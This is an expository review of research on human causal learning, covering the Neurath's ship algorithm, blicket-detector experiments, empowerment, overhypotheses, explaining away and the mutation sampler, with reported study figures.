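In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), Bramley, Dayan and colleagues analysed three experiments in which people worked out how the parts of several devices were connected. Each device appeared on a screen as a few grey circles. For each test, participants set every circle to on, off or free to vary, and saw which of the free ones lit up. They then drew arrows to show the connections they thought most likely. Each pair of circles could have an arrow in either direction or none, so guessing would get a third of the pairs right.

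| Participants | Circles per device | Tests per device | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 3 | 12 | 67% |
| 120 | 3 | 6 | 56% |
| The same 120 | 4 | 8 | 54% |
| 111, not told how reliable the links were | 3 | 6 | 61% |

People clearly learned something, but in nearly every condition of the two newer experiments, a learner who applied Bayes' theorem exactly to the same test results would have done better. The tests people chose were more informative than random tests but less informative than those selected using the formula.

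One reason is that people did not adjust their tests much to what they had already learned. The formula favours starting with the simplest test, switching on one circle and leaving the rest free. In the experiment with 120 people, an ideal learner always began with this test but used it less than half the time by the end, when the remaining doubts were mostly about whether links were direct or indirect. People used this kind of test for 57 percent of their first tests and 50 percent of their last.

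As a result, people often missed the test that distinguishes a chain from a chain with an extra direct arrow. In the experiment with 111 people, 17 drew the extra arrow when the true graph was a chain. When a chain came up again as the last problem, 11 drew it, but only one person made the mistake both times.

### The Neurath's ship algorithm

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one beam at a time while the rest keeps them afloat. Bramley and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for a learner who cannot keep track of hundreds of graphs. The learner keeps one graph at a time and remembers only the test results since that graph last changed.

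1. Run a test and add the result to the remembered ones.
2. Pick one pair of variables. Assume the rest of the graph is correct, and work out how probable each option for that pair (an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow) is in light of the remembered results.
3. Choose one of the options, favouring the more probable ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then stop. If the graph has changed, forget the remembered results. If not, keep them.

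Two numbers describe how each person does this. One is the average number of pairs they reconsider after each test, which was between one and two for the typical participant. The other is a power ω to which the probabilities in step 3 are raised. At ω = 0 the learner picks an option at random, at ω = 1 they pick each option in proportion to its probability, and at very high values they always pick the most probable one. Typical values ranged from 4 to 9, so people usually, but not always, moved to the more probable option. Always doing so is faster, but a learner can get stuck with a graph that no single change would improve, even though a very different graph would fit better.

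The current graph already reflects the old results. A learner who starts the next search from that graph therefore keeps some of what those results showed, even after forgetting them.

The order in which the learner considers the pairs matters. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, and links and lights are as unreliable as in the earlier example. A learner who has so far drawn only A → B switches on A, sees B and C come on, and reconsiders the pair A and C. With nothing else in the graph to explain it, C had a 0.1 probability of coming on without an arrow from A to C and 0.82 with one, so the learner will probably add the arrow by mistake. If the learner had already drawn B → C, the probabilities would be 0.82 without the extra arrow and 0.96 with it, so the result would barely help the learner decide whether to add it. This learner can also see why holding B off would help test for a direct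 link from A to C.

In the algorithm, the learner first picks a small question that the remembered results leave uncertain, then finds the test that best answers it. The question might be whether two variables are linked, what one variable affects, or whether the current graph does better than a graph with no links. A test can answer one of these questions very well and still look inefficient to someone comparing all 25 graphs.

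Participants' explanations fit this quite well. In the last problem of the experiment with 111 people, participants wrote down why they had chosen each test. At first they mostly wanted to know what one circle could affect. Later they most often wanted to know whether a specific link existed, and towards the end more of them were checking their current answer or trying to find out how random the device was. Only five people gave the same kind of reason for all six tests.

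### What the algorithm explains

People's answers change less from one test to the next than they would under exact Bayesian learning. On the devices with four circles, participants changed an average of 1.7 of the six pairs between one drawing and the next. Someone who drew a new graph each time according to the exact Bayesian probabilities would have changed 2.9. Laziness does not explain the difference, because participants had to mark every pair again after each test without seeing their previous drawing. The more successful participants changed even fewer pairs. When participants did change their answers, the new answers tended to fit the latest results without accounting for earlier ones.

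The algorithm also explains why participants' judgments can look Bayesian on average even if no individual's do. Averaged over participants, the final drawings resembled the probabilities an ideal learner would have assigned to each arrow. But each person seemed to have only one graph in mind. When participants predicted the outcome of a test, their predictions matched their own latest drawing slightly better than an average over all possible graphs.

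Bramley and colleagues compared the Neurath's ship algorithm with several alternatives, using a score that penalises extra adjustable parameters, where lower is better. Across all 370 participants, Neurath's ship scored about 93,400 and exact Bayesian learning about 120,700. A much cruder rule scored 94,300. It adds an arrow from whatever the learner switched on to everything that lit up, and removes any arrow to things that stayed off. This rule scored better than Neurath's ship in the experiment with 111 people.

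The evidence against exact Bayesian learning is much stronger than the evidence for Neurath's ship. When people were analyzed individually, Neurath's ship best described only 85 of them. Another 102 were best described by a rule on which people keep their graph until something surprising happens, then choose a new one using all the evidence so far. The count for Neurath's ship may be too low, because the analysis often misclassified simulated learners who followed it as making random small changes. Exact Bayesian learning best described fewer than 30 people. None of them were in the experiment with the hardest problems, and those in the easiest experiment got 93 percent of the pairs right.

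For the choice of tests, models in which people focus on a small question were the best description of about three quarters of participants.

### Events in continuous time

In these experiments, each test starts afresh, and anything that is going to light up does so immediately. Outside the laboratory, effects take time and causes overlap. *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* (Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a puppy that is unusually excited one evening. The cause might be the new dog food at five o'clock or the flowers on the walk at six, and the puppy may still be happy about dinner when it smells the flowers. An owner who always feeds the puppy beside the flower bed will never find out which caused the excitement. Varying the time between dinner and the walk would help.

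Timing gives a learner information that a snapshot lacks. If the three lights at the start of this section came on one after another, a learner could tell the three graphs apart just by watching the order. The length of the delays also helps. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, an effect followed its cause after 1.5 seconds on average, so a direct effect of A should arrive after about 1.5 seconds and one that goes through B after about 3. This difference is easy to see for the devices whose delays varied by only about 0.1 seconds, but harder to see for those whose delays varied by about 0.7 seconds.

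It is hard to tell which event caused which. If A and B have both come on twice in the last few seconds and C now comes on, any of those four events might be the cause, and some of their effects may not have happened yet. The devices could also contain loops, which an ordinary causal graph rules out, so one activation could set off a long series of others. Participants could activate a component or block it for a while. Unlike do(X = x), activating a component did not cut it off from its usual causes, and it could come on again by itself a moment later.

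Across two experiments, people's accuracy depended on both how informative and how complicated the events they produced were. People seemed to know this, and chose when and where to act so that the results would be informative but still simple enough to follow. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power would consider only how informative the events were, but a person who sets off ten components at once may produce more information than they can use.

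*Less is more*, a later study, used quantities that constantly change, like the heart rate and blood pressure an anaesthetist watches during surgery. It proposes that people focus mainly on what happens during their own interventions, and mainly on the direct effects of the variable they are controlling. In the study's modelling, this strategy is about as accurate as using all the data, even though it ignores almost half of it. That makes sense because the ignored data come from passive observation and are harder to interpret.

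This kind of focus can again lead people to mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. People who already had accurate expectations about how the variables were related made this error less often. An earlier study by Bob Rehder and colleagues found that slowing the system down also made the error less common, because people could see the intermediate step happen, but they then made more errors overall.

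### Comparison with other animals

Many animals learn from the results of their own actions. In 2024 Goddu and Gopnik, in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, argued that human causal knowledge differs in how far it has come loose from the learner's own actions and from particular situations. They distinguish three kinds:

- First-personal knowledge concerns one's own actions. A dog learns that barking gets somebody to open the door.
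- Third-personal knowledge concerns the actions of others. A child sees someone crack a nut with a rock and realises that doing the same would crack another nut.
- Impersonal knowledge does not depend on anyone's actions. A person sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall, and works out that shaking the branch by hand would also bring down fruit.

Human infants first learn causes from their own actions, then by copying other people's. At three months, a baby with a ribbon running from its foot to a mobile quickly learns to move the mobile by kicking, but has to learn again if the ribbon is tied to the other foot. By nine months, babies can produce a new effect with an object by copying what an adult did to it. At fourteen months, babies who have seen an adult touch a box with the forehead to light it up will do the same. If the adult's hands were wrapped in a blanket, babies use their own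 hands instead, which suggests that they are copying the goal and not just the movement.

Children take longer to develop causal knowledge that isn't tied to a person's actions. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against a block, which made a light come on. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car against the block. Other two-year-olds saw the car move by itself with the same result. They looked towards the light when the car reached the block, so they had learned to expect it, but they did not push the car themselves. In terms of Pearl's levels, they had learned the association but did not use it to intervene. Children usually begin to do so at around four.

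Most other animals seem much more limited than humans in this kind of learning. Even chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have trouble learning how to intervene from events they did not deliberately cause. In one experiment, a person waved two sticks to show chimpanzees that one was rigid and the other floppy. The chimpanzees did not reliably choose the rigid stick to reach for food, and often kept trying with the floppy one.

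There are exceptions. Goddu and Gopnik cite experiments in which rats seem to learn a causal structure by watching and then act on it. In another experiment, apes used a trail of yogurt drips to find hidden yogurt, but only if the drips had appeared after someone hid it. Some imitation in other primates is probably genuine too, though an animal that sees another use a stone may become interested in stones and then learn how to use them by trial and error.

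The comparison also depends on what counts as causal knowledge. Goddu and Gopnik count only knowledge that can guide an intervention. Babies look longer at events that seem physically impossible, such as an object floating in midair, and some psychologists take this to show that babies understand physical causes within their first year. By Goddu and Gopnik's definition, the longer looking shows only that babies know what usually happens.

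### Empowerment

Expected information gain tells a learner which test to choose, but only once there is a list of possible graphs. A baby has no such list. Alison Gopnik has proposed that children start from something simpler, a desire for control over what happens. She and her colleagues borrow a measure from research on artificial agents called empowerment, which is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are pleasant. It uses the mutual information between actions A and outcomes O:

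I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Empowerment measures how much knowing an agent's action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, when the agent chooses how often to take each action so that this reduction is as large as possible. An ordinary light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment. A dial with eight brightness levels gives 3 bits, but a dial that picks a level at random gives none. A learner who only wanted novelty might keep turning the random dial forever, while one who wanted empowerment would lose interest.

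Yiu and colleagues argue that seeking empowerment and learning causes go together, because in the view of causation behind causal graphs, a cause is something one could change in order to change something else. But a learner who estimates control from past experience can mistake correlation for control. In the records from the toothpaste example, the old manager's price rises and the competitor's share a full bit of mutual information, although the manager was only following the competitor. To find out what they control, learners have to vary their actions independently of their circumstances.

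Babies seem to learn what their actions cause by trying them and watching what changes. When a mobile is tied to their foot, they alternate between kicking and keeping still, which shows them what each does but gives them less movement to enjoy than constant kicking would. In similar experiments, babies kept moving the mobile even when they hardly looked at it any more, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their own actions moved it, but not when it moved regardless of what they did.

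To test the idea more directly, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. In the first machine, bigger slots produced bigger stars. The second always produced stars of the same size, and the third produced stars of random sizes. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the mutual information between slot choice and star size is 1.58 bits for the first machine and zero for the other two.

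Participants then had to make an extra-small star, which none of the machines had produced. Each machine now had an extra-small slot, and 46 percent of children and 81 percent of adults correctly chose the slot on the machine where slot size mattered. When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49 percent of children and 75 percent of adults chose that machine.

These results show that people recognise control and use it when they have a task. They are weaker evidence that a desire for control drives learning, since anyone asked to make stars of a particular size needs a machine that can do it. Play should be a better test because it has no set task. When asked which machine they would keep to play with, 59 percent of adults still chose the one they could control, but children chose about evenly among the three machines, with 31 percent choosing the one they could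 control.

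## How prior knowledge lets people learn from a few examples

In experiments by Bramley and colleagues, one group of adults still misjudged a third of the connections in a three-part device after twelve tests. Yet someone who flips an unfamiliar switch once and sees a lamp come on is fairly sure that the switch works the lamp. Someone who takes a new pill once and loses a headache is much less sure that the pill worked, although the evidence has the same form. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011) attribute this difference to prior knowledge. People expect a switch to work every time, and little else could have turned on the lamp at that moment. They also know that pills often fail and that headaches often pass on their own.

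### The blicket detector and backwards blocking

Much of the evidence comes from a toy called the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. The experimenter tells children that the objects that work are called blickets. Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Clark Glymour devised the detector to find out whether children learn causes in the way that causal graphs prescribe. In *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, Gopnik (2021) recalls that when she raised this idea with Glymour in 1989, he replied that causal graph methods were designed to do things that humans couldn't.

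In the best-known test, blocks A and B light the box together, then A lights it alone, and the learner must judge whether B is a blicket. Suppose that a third of all blocks are blickets and that the box lights if and only if at least one blicket is on it. Each block either is or isn't a blicket, which gives four possibilities. The learner drops those that conflict with the results and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

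| | Before any test | After A and B light the box together | After A lights it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A is | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Only B is | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Both are | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Chance that A is a blicket | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chance that B is a blicket | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The chance that B is a blicket rises to 0.6 after the joint test. It falls back to one third after A lights the box alone, because A's power fully explains why the box lit the first time. In general, if a share ρ of blocks are blickets, the chance for each block is 1/(2 − ρ) after the joint test, and B's chance returns to ρ after A lights the box alone. Psychologists call this backwards blocking because it reverses the two stages of blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce it, because it changes only the strengths of signals that are present, and B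 is absent from the last test. Later association models also adjust absent signals, but they use only how often events occur together, so under these models the share of blickets among other blocks should make no difference.

Four-year-olds take into account how common blickets are. In 2004 David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik first showed children twelve blocks, of which either two or ten lit the box, and then ran the test with two new blocks, A and B. Every child called A a blicket. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), 25 percent called B a blicket when blickets were rare, and 81 percent did when they were common.

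### Graded judgements

Adults can give finer-grained answers. Griffiths and colleagues told 60 college students that some golf pencils contained "super lead" and that a scanner could detect it. The scanner was a disguised coffee maker that the experimenter controlled. Depending on the group, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of the first 12 pencils set it off. The students then rated two new pencils, A and B, from 1 to 7 before either was scanned, after both were scanned together, and after A was scanned alone.

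The joint scan should matter most, according to the formula, when super pencils are rare. It raises each pencil's chance of being super from 0.17 to 0.55 if one in six is super, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 if five in six are. Ratings rose clearly in the two groups with the fewest super pencils and hardly at all in the others. After the last scan, all 60 students gave A the top rating, and B's rating returned to its starting level in four of the five groups. Across 30 average ratings, the correlation with the formula was 0.97, and the only number in the formula was the share of super pencils that each group had seen. The correlation with causal power was 0.33, because causal power does not depend on that share.

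A student could reach nearly the same answers with a simpler strategy, by deducing that A is super, noticing that nothing definite follows about B, and guessing from the share of super pencils. To rule this out, Griffiths and colleagues ran a version in which no pencil went on the scanner alone. Twenty more students learned that one pencil in six was super. They then saw A and B set off the scanner together, followed by A and C together.

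| | Chance by Bayes' theorem | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pencil before any scan | 0.17 | 2.48 |
| A and B after the first scan | 0.55 | 4.60 |
| A after the second scan | 0.88 | 6.70 |
| B and C after the second scan | 0.27 | 3.43 |

The students put all four in the right order. They even lowered their rating of B after a scan that did not include it, because A alone could now explain both results. A strategy of deducing and then guessing gives no reason to lower that rating. But the students' ratings of A were more cautious than the theorem's predictions. The correlation of 0.98 doesn't show this, because ratings can correlate highly with predictions and still be too close to the middle.

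Sixteen four-year-olds did a version of this with blocks. They called A a blicket 87 percent of the time, B 63 percent and C 50 percent. When a new pair of blocks had lit the box together just once, they called each block a blicket 87 percent of the time, where Bayes' theorem gives 0.55. The children said yes far too often, so their answers matched the theorem only in the direction they moved.

### What three-year-olds are missing

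Three-year-olds called B a blicket about 80 percent of the time whether blickets were rare or common. Sobel (2011), in *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility*, argues that they can make the inference but lack knowledge it depends on. The reasoning in the table above depends on assuming that something stable about a blicket makes the box light up. Without that assumption, a block that was on the box when it lit looks like a good candidate.

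If so, three-year-olds should do better when they understand why an object has its effect. Most children know by that age that people want things and react when they get them, so Sobel and Sarah Munro glued cardboard eyes to the box, had it "talk" with the experimenter, and told children that the box, Mr. Blicket, lit up for things he liked. Now 93 percent of three-year-olds said that he liked B when he liked most things, and 44 percent said so when he liked few.

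The children's answers do not seem to be explained by Mr. Blicket being more fun than a box. When he lit up for things he was "thinking about", which three-year-olds understand less well than liking, 72 percent picked B even though such things were rare. The same percentage picked B when a box without eyes lit up by itself at the start. Afterwards Sobel tested ninety of the children on whether objects with the same effect have the same insides. Those who thought so were more likely to have taken the share of blickets into account, as Sobel's explanation predicts, but a correlation among children of the same age does not establish which understanding came first.

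Children make simpler inferences at younger ages. *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* reports that most 19-month-olds reject a block that lights the box only when a known blicket is there too. *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs* describes harder tasks, in which children had to work back from an effect to the pair of blocks that would produce it. Children aged four to seven mostly did no better than chance, and only those aged eight to ten reliably succeeded.

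### Theories that generate causal graphs

The knowledge that children use here concerns blocks and boxes in general, including ones the child has never seen, and none of it is itself a causal graph. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, call such knowledge a causal theory and compare its role to that of Newton's physics in Edmond Halley's discovery about comets. In 1695 Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. Newton's theory allowed two explanations, either three comets on open paths or one comet on an ellipse. Because there were only two options, just three sightings were enough to choose between them.

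A causal theory has three parts:

- An ontology lists the kinds of things there are. For the detector, these are blocks, boxes, the act of placing a block and the box lighting up.
- Plausibility rules state which kinds of things can affect which. Placing a block can light the box, but the light cannot make the experimenter place a block.
- Functional form describes how causes produce the effect, for example that one blicket is enough and never fails.

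Together these generate the graphs that the learner uses the data to choose between. Two blocks and a box make three variables, which allow 25 graphs. If arrows can run only from blocks to the box, four graphs are left, matching the four rows of the table for A and B. With four blocks, the same restriction reduces 29,281 graphs to 16. The functional form then makes each result more informative. If a blicket never fails to activate the box, one failure proves that a block is not a blicket, whereas an unreliable box would require many tests.

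Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare a theory to a grammar, which determines which sentences are possible without listing them. The theory that behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms allows smoking to cause lung cancer and lung cancer to cause coughing. It rules out coughing as a cause of flu, so a learner who holds the theory never has to consider that possibility, however often the two occur together.

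Older experiments show people using each part of this prior knowledge. Children more readily judge two blocks to be the same kind of thing when the blocks look different but both light the detector than when they look alike but only one lights it. They expect a lamp rather than a fan to make a spot of light, and a fan rather than a tuning fork to blow out a candle. To study functional form, Michael Waldmann told people that a yellow drink raised animals' heart rate by 3 points and a blue one by 7, then asked about a mixture. Whether they averaged the two numbers depended on whether they believed the drinks worked through their taste or their strength. Five-year-olds are less flexible. In one study, they applied the same rule to a balance beam, where the difference between two weights matters, and a ramp, where the ratio matters.

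Participants in the experiments on mice and genes needed dozens of cases because they knew only that a chemical might affect a gene, with any strength. People need only a handful of cases to learn about a physical device, and a single collision between two balls can be enough because people have precise expectations about where and when the second ball should move.

One objection is that a researcher who can choose the theory can fit any result. Griffiths and colleagues accept this for the Bayesian approach as a whole, which they think researchers should judge by whether it is useful. They reply that their specific model could have failed, for instance if students had ignored the share of super pencils. That reply is fair for the pencil experiments, where they took the model's only number from what the students saw. They also concede that someone could probably build an association model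 that matches their results, and leave open whether it would be as simple.

Prior knowledge can also be wrong, and careful inference from it then leads to confident mistakes. But *Causal reasoning without mechanism* describes work by Laura Schulz, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Griffiths in which regular patterns in the evidence could override preschoolers' initial theories about which kinds of cause go with which kinds of effect.

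### Overhypotheses

People have to learn most of this general knowledge too. A learned expectation about how a whole class of causal systems works is called an overhypothesis. The learner can revise it with the same evidence that identifies the blickets, by considering every combination of a structure s (which blocks are blickets) and a form f (how blickets make the box go). *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* gives the update after someone puts a set of blocks q on the box and sees the outcome o:

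P(s, f | q, o) ∝ P(q, o | s, f) × P(s, f)

Knowledge of s is of little use once those blocks are back in their container, but the learner can apply knowledge of f to the next set.

Griffiths and colleagues tested this by varying how reliable the scanner seemed. Half of 24 students saw six pencils that each set off the scanner either every time or never. The other half saw pencils that set it off on some tries but not others. All the students then saw two new pencils, A and B. A set off the scanner, B did not, and the two together did so twice. Students who had seen a reliable scanner rated B's chance of being super at 0.58 out of 10, while those who had seen an unreliable one rated it at 3.75. So a few minutes with six pencils changed what students inferred about new pencils from the same four results.

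Among 24 four-year-olds the effect looks even larger, with 8 percent calling B a blicket after a reliable box and 79 percent after an unreliable one. But another trial suggests the children were not reasoning as the model does. When B failed once and never went on the box with A, only 21 percent of answers after an unreliable box were yes. The two times the box lit with A and B on it together should add almost nothing to the evidence for B, since A could explain them. With the settings that Griffiths and colleagues used for adults, they raise the probability that B is a blicket from 36 to 40 percent. Adults gave B much the same rating in both trials. The children probably did learn that failures meant less with this box, but then gave B credit for being on the box when it lit. They also failed to treat three failures as stronger evidence than one.

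Another overhypothesis concerns how causes combine. Most people assume that a single blicket is enough to light the box, but a machine could require two at once. Suppose neither A nor B lights the box alone, but the two together do. Assume, with invented figures, that half of all blocks are blickets and that, under either rule, the box fails to light one time in ten when it should. These results are then nearly five times as probable if the box needs two blickets as if it needs one. A learner who initially thought the one-blicket rule twice as likely should now favour the two-blicket rule, but a learner who thought it nine times as likely should still prefer the one-blicket rule and conclude that probably only one of the blocks is a blicket, and that the box failed to respond when that block was tested alone. The same results with a second set of blocks would lead that learner to favour the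 two-blicket rule too.

In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues compared children and adults on this kind of problem. Gopnik describes the experiment in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. Participants first saw evidence either that individual blocks made the machine go or that only a combination did. They then saw new blocks, with results that fitted both rules, and had to make the machine go themselves. Both age groups initially thought the combination rule less likely. Children and adults did equally well when the earlier evidence had favoured individual blocks, but when it had favoured combinations, only the children put the right combinations on the machine. An earlier conference paper by Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths reports that children can learn such a rule from a handful of events. Later studies found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru,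 and low-income children in the American preschool programme Head Start also did well. Researchers have since given blicket tests to language models.

Prior beliefs also affect how people explain behaviour. Adults, particularly in Western cultures, tend to explain what people do by their character. But if two dolls both avoid a skateboard and both try a diving board, the toys are a better explanation than the dolls' personalities. Younger children follow such evidence more accurately than older learners when it points to an explanation that the older learners find unlikely.

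One explanation is that adults, like the learner with odds of nine to one, can't be swayed by a few odd results because they have seen so many devices that need only one cause. Gopnik adds that childhood may be a period of wide exploration, when children try improbable ideas that adults no longer consider. These experiments do not distinguish a weaker starting belief from a wider search. Either could put children at a disadvantage when the ordinary rule is right, though it did not in this task.

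### Testimony, language and imitation

Children can also learn that a block is a blicket from what someone tells them. In Bayesian terms, the claim changes the learner's starting belief about that block. Suppose again that a third of blocks are blickets, and that a person who judges blocks correctly nine times out of ten says that B is one. The probability that B is a blicket rises from 33 to 82 percent. If A and B then light the box together and A lights it alone, the probability for B ends at 82 percent, instead of the 33 percent it would be without the claim. If the person was only guessing, the claim should not change the learner's belief.

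Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, had an adult tell four-year-olds which of two blocks was better at starting a machine. The adult either claimed to know or admitted to guessing. The children then watched the other block work more often. They gave the adult's recommendation more weight when the adult had claimed to know. This was sensible, because both blocks worked only some of the time and a short run of results could mislead.

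Language also helps in less direct ways. Preschoolers expect objects with the same name to have the same hidden insides, so the word "blicket" alone suggests there is something to find. The wording of a description can matter too. Two-year-olds who saw the toy car move by itself did not push it, but in similar experiments children of that age did try the action when an adult had described the event in causal terms, saying that one thing made another go.

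By imitating others, a child can learn that an action works without learning why. Sobel told children that objects with blickets inside made a machine go, put objects A and B on it together, and then opened a door in A to show that it was empty. When asked to start the machine, most four-year-olds used only B. Three-year-olds more often put both objects on, as the experimenter had, although they too could say that the blicket was in B. Copying everything is safe for someone who isn't sure which steps matter, but it preserves the useless ones. People who know the mechanism can also try actions that nobody has demonstrated. Goddu and Gopnik give the example of a person with a jammed front door, who can try another key, jiggle the knob or insert a bent paperclip.

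### The search problem

A learner can use Bayes' theorem to compare hypotheses they have already thought of. With two blocks, it is easy to list them all. But even under the simplest blicket theory, the number of hypotheses doubles with every block, reaching about a thousand for ten blocks and a million for twenty. Considering different rules the machine might follow multiplies the number again. Outside the laboratory, the learner may not have thought of the right theory. Griffiths and colleagues say that their model describes which conclusions the evidence supports, not the mental steps that lead to them, and that their experiments involved few causes and no unknown ones.

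Gopnik discusses two partial answers. The first is sampling. A learner considers a few hypotheses rather than all of them, choosing at random but with more probable hypotheses more likely to be chosen. This could explain why the proportion of children who answer yes to a question resembles a probability. If the probability that B is a blicket is one third, and each child considers just one hypothesis, about a third of the children will say yes, even though no child assigns it a probability of one third. Experiments have found signs of such sampling in children and adults. The local search through graphs described in the previous section is a related idea.

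People can also identify causes by acting. Gopnik recalls that children in the first blicket experiments kept trying to grab the blocks and put them on the machine, which she saw as a disadvantage of studying children rather than computers. Schulz and Bonawitz later showed that much of this grabbing is useful, because children's play often includes actions that reveal which of several possible causes is at work.

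Both answers still require the learner to start with some prior knowledge. A child can sample the combination rule only if they can think of it, and can test it only after suspecting that two blocks might be needed. Theories make the search among graphs manageable, but the learner then has to search among theories, which far outnumber graphs.

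## Predicting and explaining with a causal model, and where people go wrong

Someone with a causal model can use it to reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds whenever someone burns toast or takes a steamy shower, and at no other time. Burnt toast and steamy showers each occur on half of all mornings, independently of each other. The graph is toast → alarm ← shower, and four kinds of morning are equally likely: toast only, shower only, both, and neither.

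Reasoning from cause to effect is easy here. If the toast is burning, the alarm will sound. If it isn't, the alarm will sound half the time because of the shower. Reasoning from effect to cause takes Bayes' theorem. Someone who hears the alarm can rule out the mornings with neither cause, and toast burned on two of the three kinds that remain:

P(toast | alarm) = P(alarm | toast) × P(toast) / P(alarm) = 1 × ½ / ¾ = ⅔

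Now the listener learns that someone has just had a shower. Only two kinds of morning fit, shower only and shower and burnt toast, so the chance of burnt toast returns to one half. Psychologists call this explaining away. The shower has no influence on the toast, and learning about it helps the listener guess whether the toast burnt only if they know that the alarm sounded.

Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, point out that explaining away depends on the causes being substitutes. Suppose instead that the alarm sounds on nine in ten mornings with both toast and steam, and on one in ten other mornings. Hearing it raises the chance of burnt toast to 83 percent, and learning about the shower raises it further, to 90 percent.

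People also reason this way about other people. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick asked participants to judge whether the writer of an essay supporting Fidel Castro liked him. The writer had either chosen a side or been assigned one at random, with a 50 percent chance of each. When participants learned that the side was assigned, they became less confident that the writer liked Castro.

A causal story can also improve diagnosis. People who estimate the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram often neglect how rare the cancer is. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum found in 2007 that people make this mistake less often when they are told that benign cysts can also cause a positive result.

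People are more confident when they predict an effect from its cause than when they infer a cause from its effect, even when the two inferences should be equally probable. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people which was more likely, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities should be the same, but more people chose the first than the second. One reason may be that people overlook other causes, such as the father's genes, when they predict an effect, though they consider them when they infer a cause.

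### Weak explaining away and violations of independence

When an effect has occurred, explaining away can be measured by how much less likely people judge the first cause to be if the second cause was present than if it was absent. For the alarm, the difference should be 1 − ½ = 0.5. In *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, Derringer and Rottman (2018) collected results from experiments by Rottman and Hastie (2016) and Rehder and Waldmann (2017), and added a new experiment.

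| Experiment | Correct difference | Average difference in people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Hastie, first experiment | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Rottman and Hastie, second experiment | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Rehder and Waldmann, two conditions | 0.46 | About 0.15 and 0.25 |
| Derringer and Rottman, one of two data sets | 0.35 | 0.09 |

People usually moved in the right direction, but never far enough.

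The other common error is to treat variables as dependent when the graph makes them independent. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* uses a network in which one cause has two possible effects. The cause is present half the time, and each effect occurs with probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it is absent. Someone who doesn't know whether the cause is present can use both effects to judge how likely it is. The cause is 80 percent likely if they see one effect and know nothing about the other, 94 percent likely if they see both, and 50 percent likely if they see one and know the other is absent. But if they already know the cause is present, each effect has a probability of 0.8 whether or not the other occurred.

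This follows from the Markov condition, a rule built into causal graphs. Once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects give further information about it. People routinely break the rule. In Rehder and Waldmann's experiments, participants judged one effect more likely if the other had occurred, by 0.06 in one condition and 0.15 in another. People make the same mistake with chains, letting the first event affect their judgement of the last even when they know what happened in the middle. They also tend to expect two independent causes of the same effect to occur together.

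Perhaps these people are reasoning correctly about a richer graph than the one in the experimenter's instructions. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which causes both fitness and weight loss. Someone who learns that a jogger has lost no weight might wonder whether the jogger also cycles less than most, and so expect the jogger to be less fit too. In 2013 Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested this kind of explanation by varying whether two effects occurred for the same reason. Participants read that people in Africa wear sunglasses and long sleeves. When both were protection from the sun, learning that someone lacked one lowered the rating for the other from 75.8 to 66.5. When the sleeves were protection from malaria, the rating fell only from 75.1 to 72.0.

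Shared mechanisms explain some violations, but probably not all of them. Derringer and Rottman recruited 230 people online and showed them fictional microbes one at a time, without saying whether features such as hair length or the shape of the nucleus were related. In one set of 58 microbes, the correct probability of a feature was 0.83 when both other features pointed to it and 0.80 when only the middle one in the network did. People's average judgements were 0.75 and 0.52. Participants had no story about mechanisms to elaborate on, and the meaning of each feature varied at random from person to person.

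People do better in some conditions. In Rehder and Waldmann's experiments, those who learned only from data made smaller errors than those who also read a description of the causes. When causal links never fail, people can almost completely ignore a variable that the graph makes irrelevant. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists a third error alongside the other two, conservatism, in which people's judgements stay closer to the middle of the scale than they should. Researchers have looked for the same errors in language models.

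### The mutation sampler

In *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, Davis and Rehder propose a single explanation for both these errors and the many judgments people get right. They suggest that people imagine a few concrete cases and answer from those, rather than calculating probabilities from a graph. The model is called the mutation sampler because each new case changes, or mutates, one variable in the previous case.

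1. Start with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent. These "prototypes" come to mind easily, because they fit a graph in which every cause promotes its effects.
2. Pick one variable at random and imagine it the other way round.
3. Compare the new case with the old one. If the new one is at least as probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the old case again.
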